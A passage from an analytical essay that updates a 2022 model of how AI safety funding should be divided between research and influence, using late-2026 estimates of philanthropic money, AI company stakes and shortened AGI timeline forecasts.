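Cook and Corlouer got their starting sum of $4 billion by assuming that about 15% of effective altruism's $32.3 billion would go to AI risk. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, $15.3 billion was left, of which Moskovitz had $8.2 billion, and 15% of that total is about $2.3 billion. (The $1.9 billion mentioned earlier comes from scaling down their $4 billion. They had rounded that figure down from $4.8 billion.)

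The 15% share is out of date too. Coefficient directed a little over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, about a third of it ($351 million) to AI. A third of the same $15.3 billion would be about $5 billion, more than Cook and Corlouer's starting estimate. One year's grants don't show how a donor will use the rest of her money, but the growing share for AI may have made up for the loss of Bankman-Fried's funding.

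Much more money may come from AI companies. Longterm Wiki estimates that, at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the company's success could bring $27–76 billion to causes that effective altruists support, after allowing for risk. If 15% of that went to AI risk, it would be $4–11 billion. Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. Longterm Wiki also values the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, but the foundation has several other priorities, so little of this should be counted as AI safety funding.

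These estimates have the same weakness as the 2022 figure, since they depend heavily on the value of a few companies. Unlike Bankman-Fried's wealth, shares in AI companies should be worth most if AI progress is fast, which is when a safety funder most needs money. But shareholders may be unable to sell quickly, and some will prefer to fund other causes. Coefficient says it doesn't know how much of the expected money will arrive, or when.

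### Timelines in November 2026

Recent AI timelines are much shorter than most of those Cook and Corlouer tested, which had medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors from the AI Futures Project thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

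Both forecasts are for AI at least as capable as AGI in Cook and Corlouer's sense, so AGI should arrive no later than the AI they predict. If it arrives in 2028, Cook and Corlouer's shortest median was two years too late and their other two were 12 and 22 years too late. The forecasts come from two groups that specialise in forecasting AI, and other forecasters may expect a longer wait. But Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in March that people with short timelines had been much more accurate than he had. Coefficient now has a team planning for transformative AI within a few years, while its other teams hedge across longer timelines.

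### How the new inputs change the split

The next table shows which way each change pushes this year's spending if nothing else changes. The parameter ρ measures how well research and influence can replace each other.

| Input | In 2022 | In late 2026 | Push on the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date for AGI | 2030, 2040 or 2050 | Around 2028 in the two forecasts | Towards influence |
| Field's yearly spending | About $90m | About $1.85bn | Slightly towards research if ρ is above 0, towards influence if below |
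| Competition factor | 0.6 | About 0.37 on the fitted curve | Towards research if ρ is above 0, towards influence if below |
| Price of research | Constant in the model | Probably higher | Towards influence if ρ is above 0, towards research if below |
| Stocks of research and influence | 27 and 12 units | Influence probably scarcer relative to research | Towards influence unless they are perfect substitutes |
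| Money likely to arrive later | Growth of existing capital | Possibly tens of billions from AI companies | Towards influence now, if late money can buy research |

The timeline change probably has the largest effect, because influence fades so quickly. It also favours quick routes to influence, such as access for evaluators.

The size of the budget matters less. At a competition factor of 0.6, raising a one-year budget from $100 million to $2 billion moves the best share for research from 76% to 78% if ρ is 0.3, and from 48% to 42% if ρ is −1. Losing Bankman-Fried's money would have slightly lowered the best share for research in the first case and slightly raised it in the second.

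Research probably costs more than it did because AI companies compete for the same people. Berger's letter says some candidates for grantmaking jobs could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at the companies. Coefficient expects other safety organisations to raise their pay too, and is encouraging some of its grantees to spend more on computing power. In the model, competition can raise the price of influence but not of research, so the model doesn't account for this change.

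Influence has probably become scarcer relative to research because it fades faster and costs more to replace. If the field had spent $100 million a year on each for four years from late 2022, the published equations imply that research would have grown from 27 to about 39 units and influence would have fallen from 12 to about 11. Calculating today's stocks with the notebook requires the actual spending totals for each, which the available grant records don't provide for the years since 2022.
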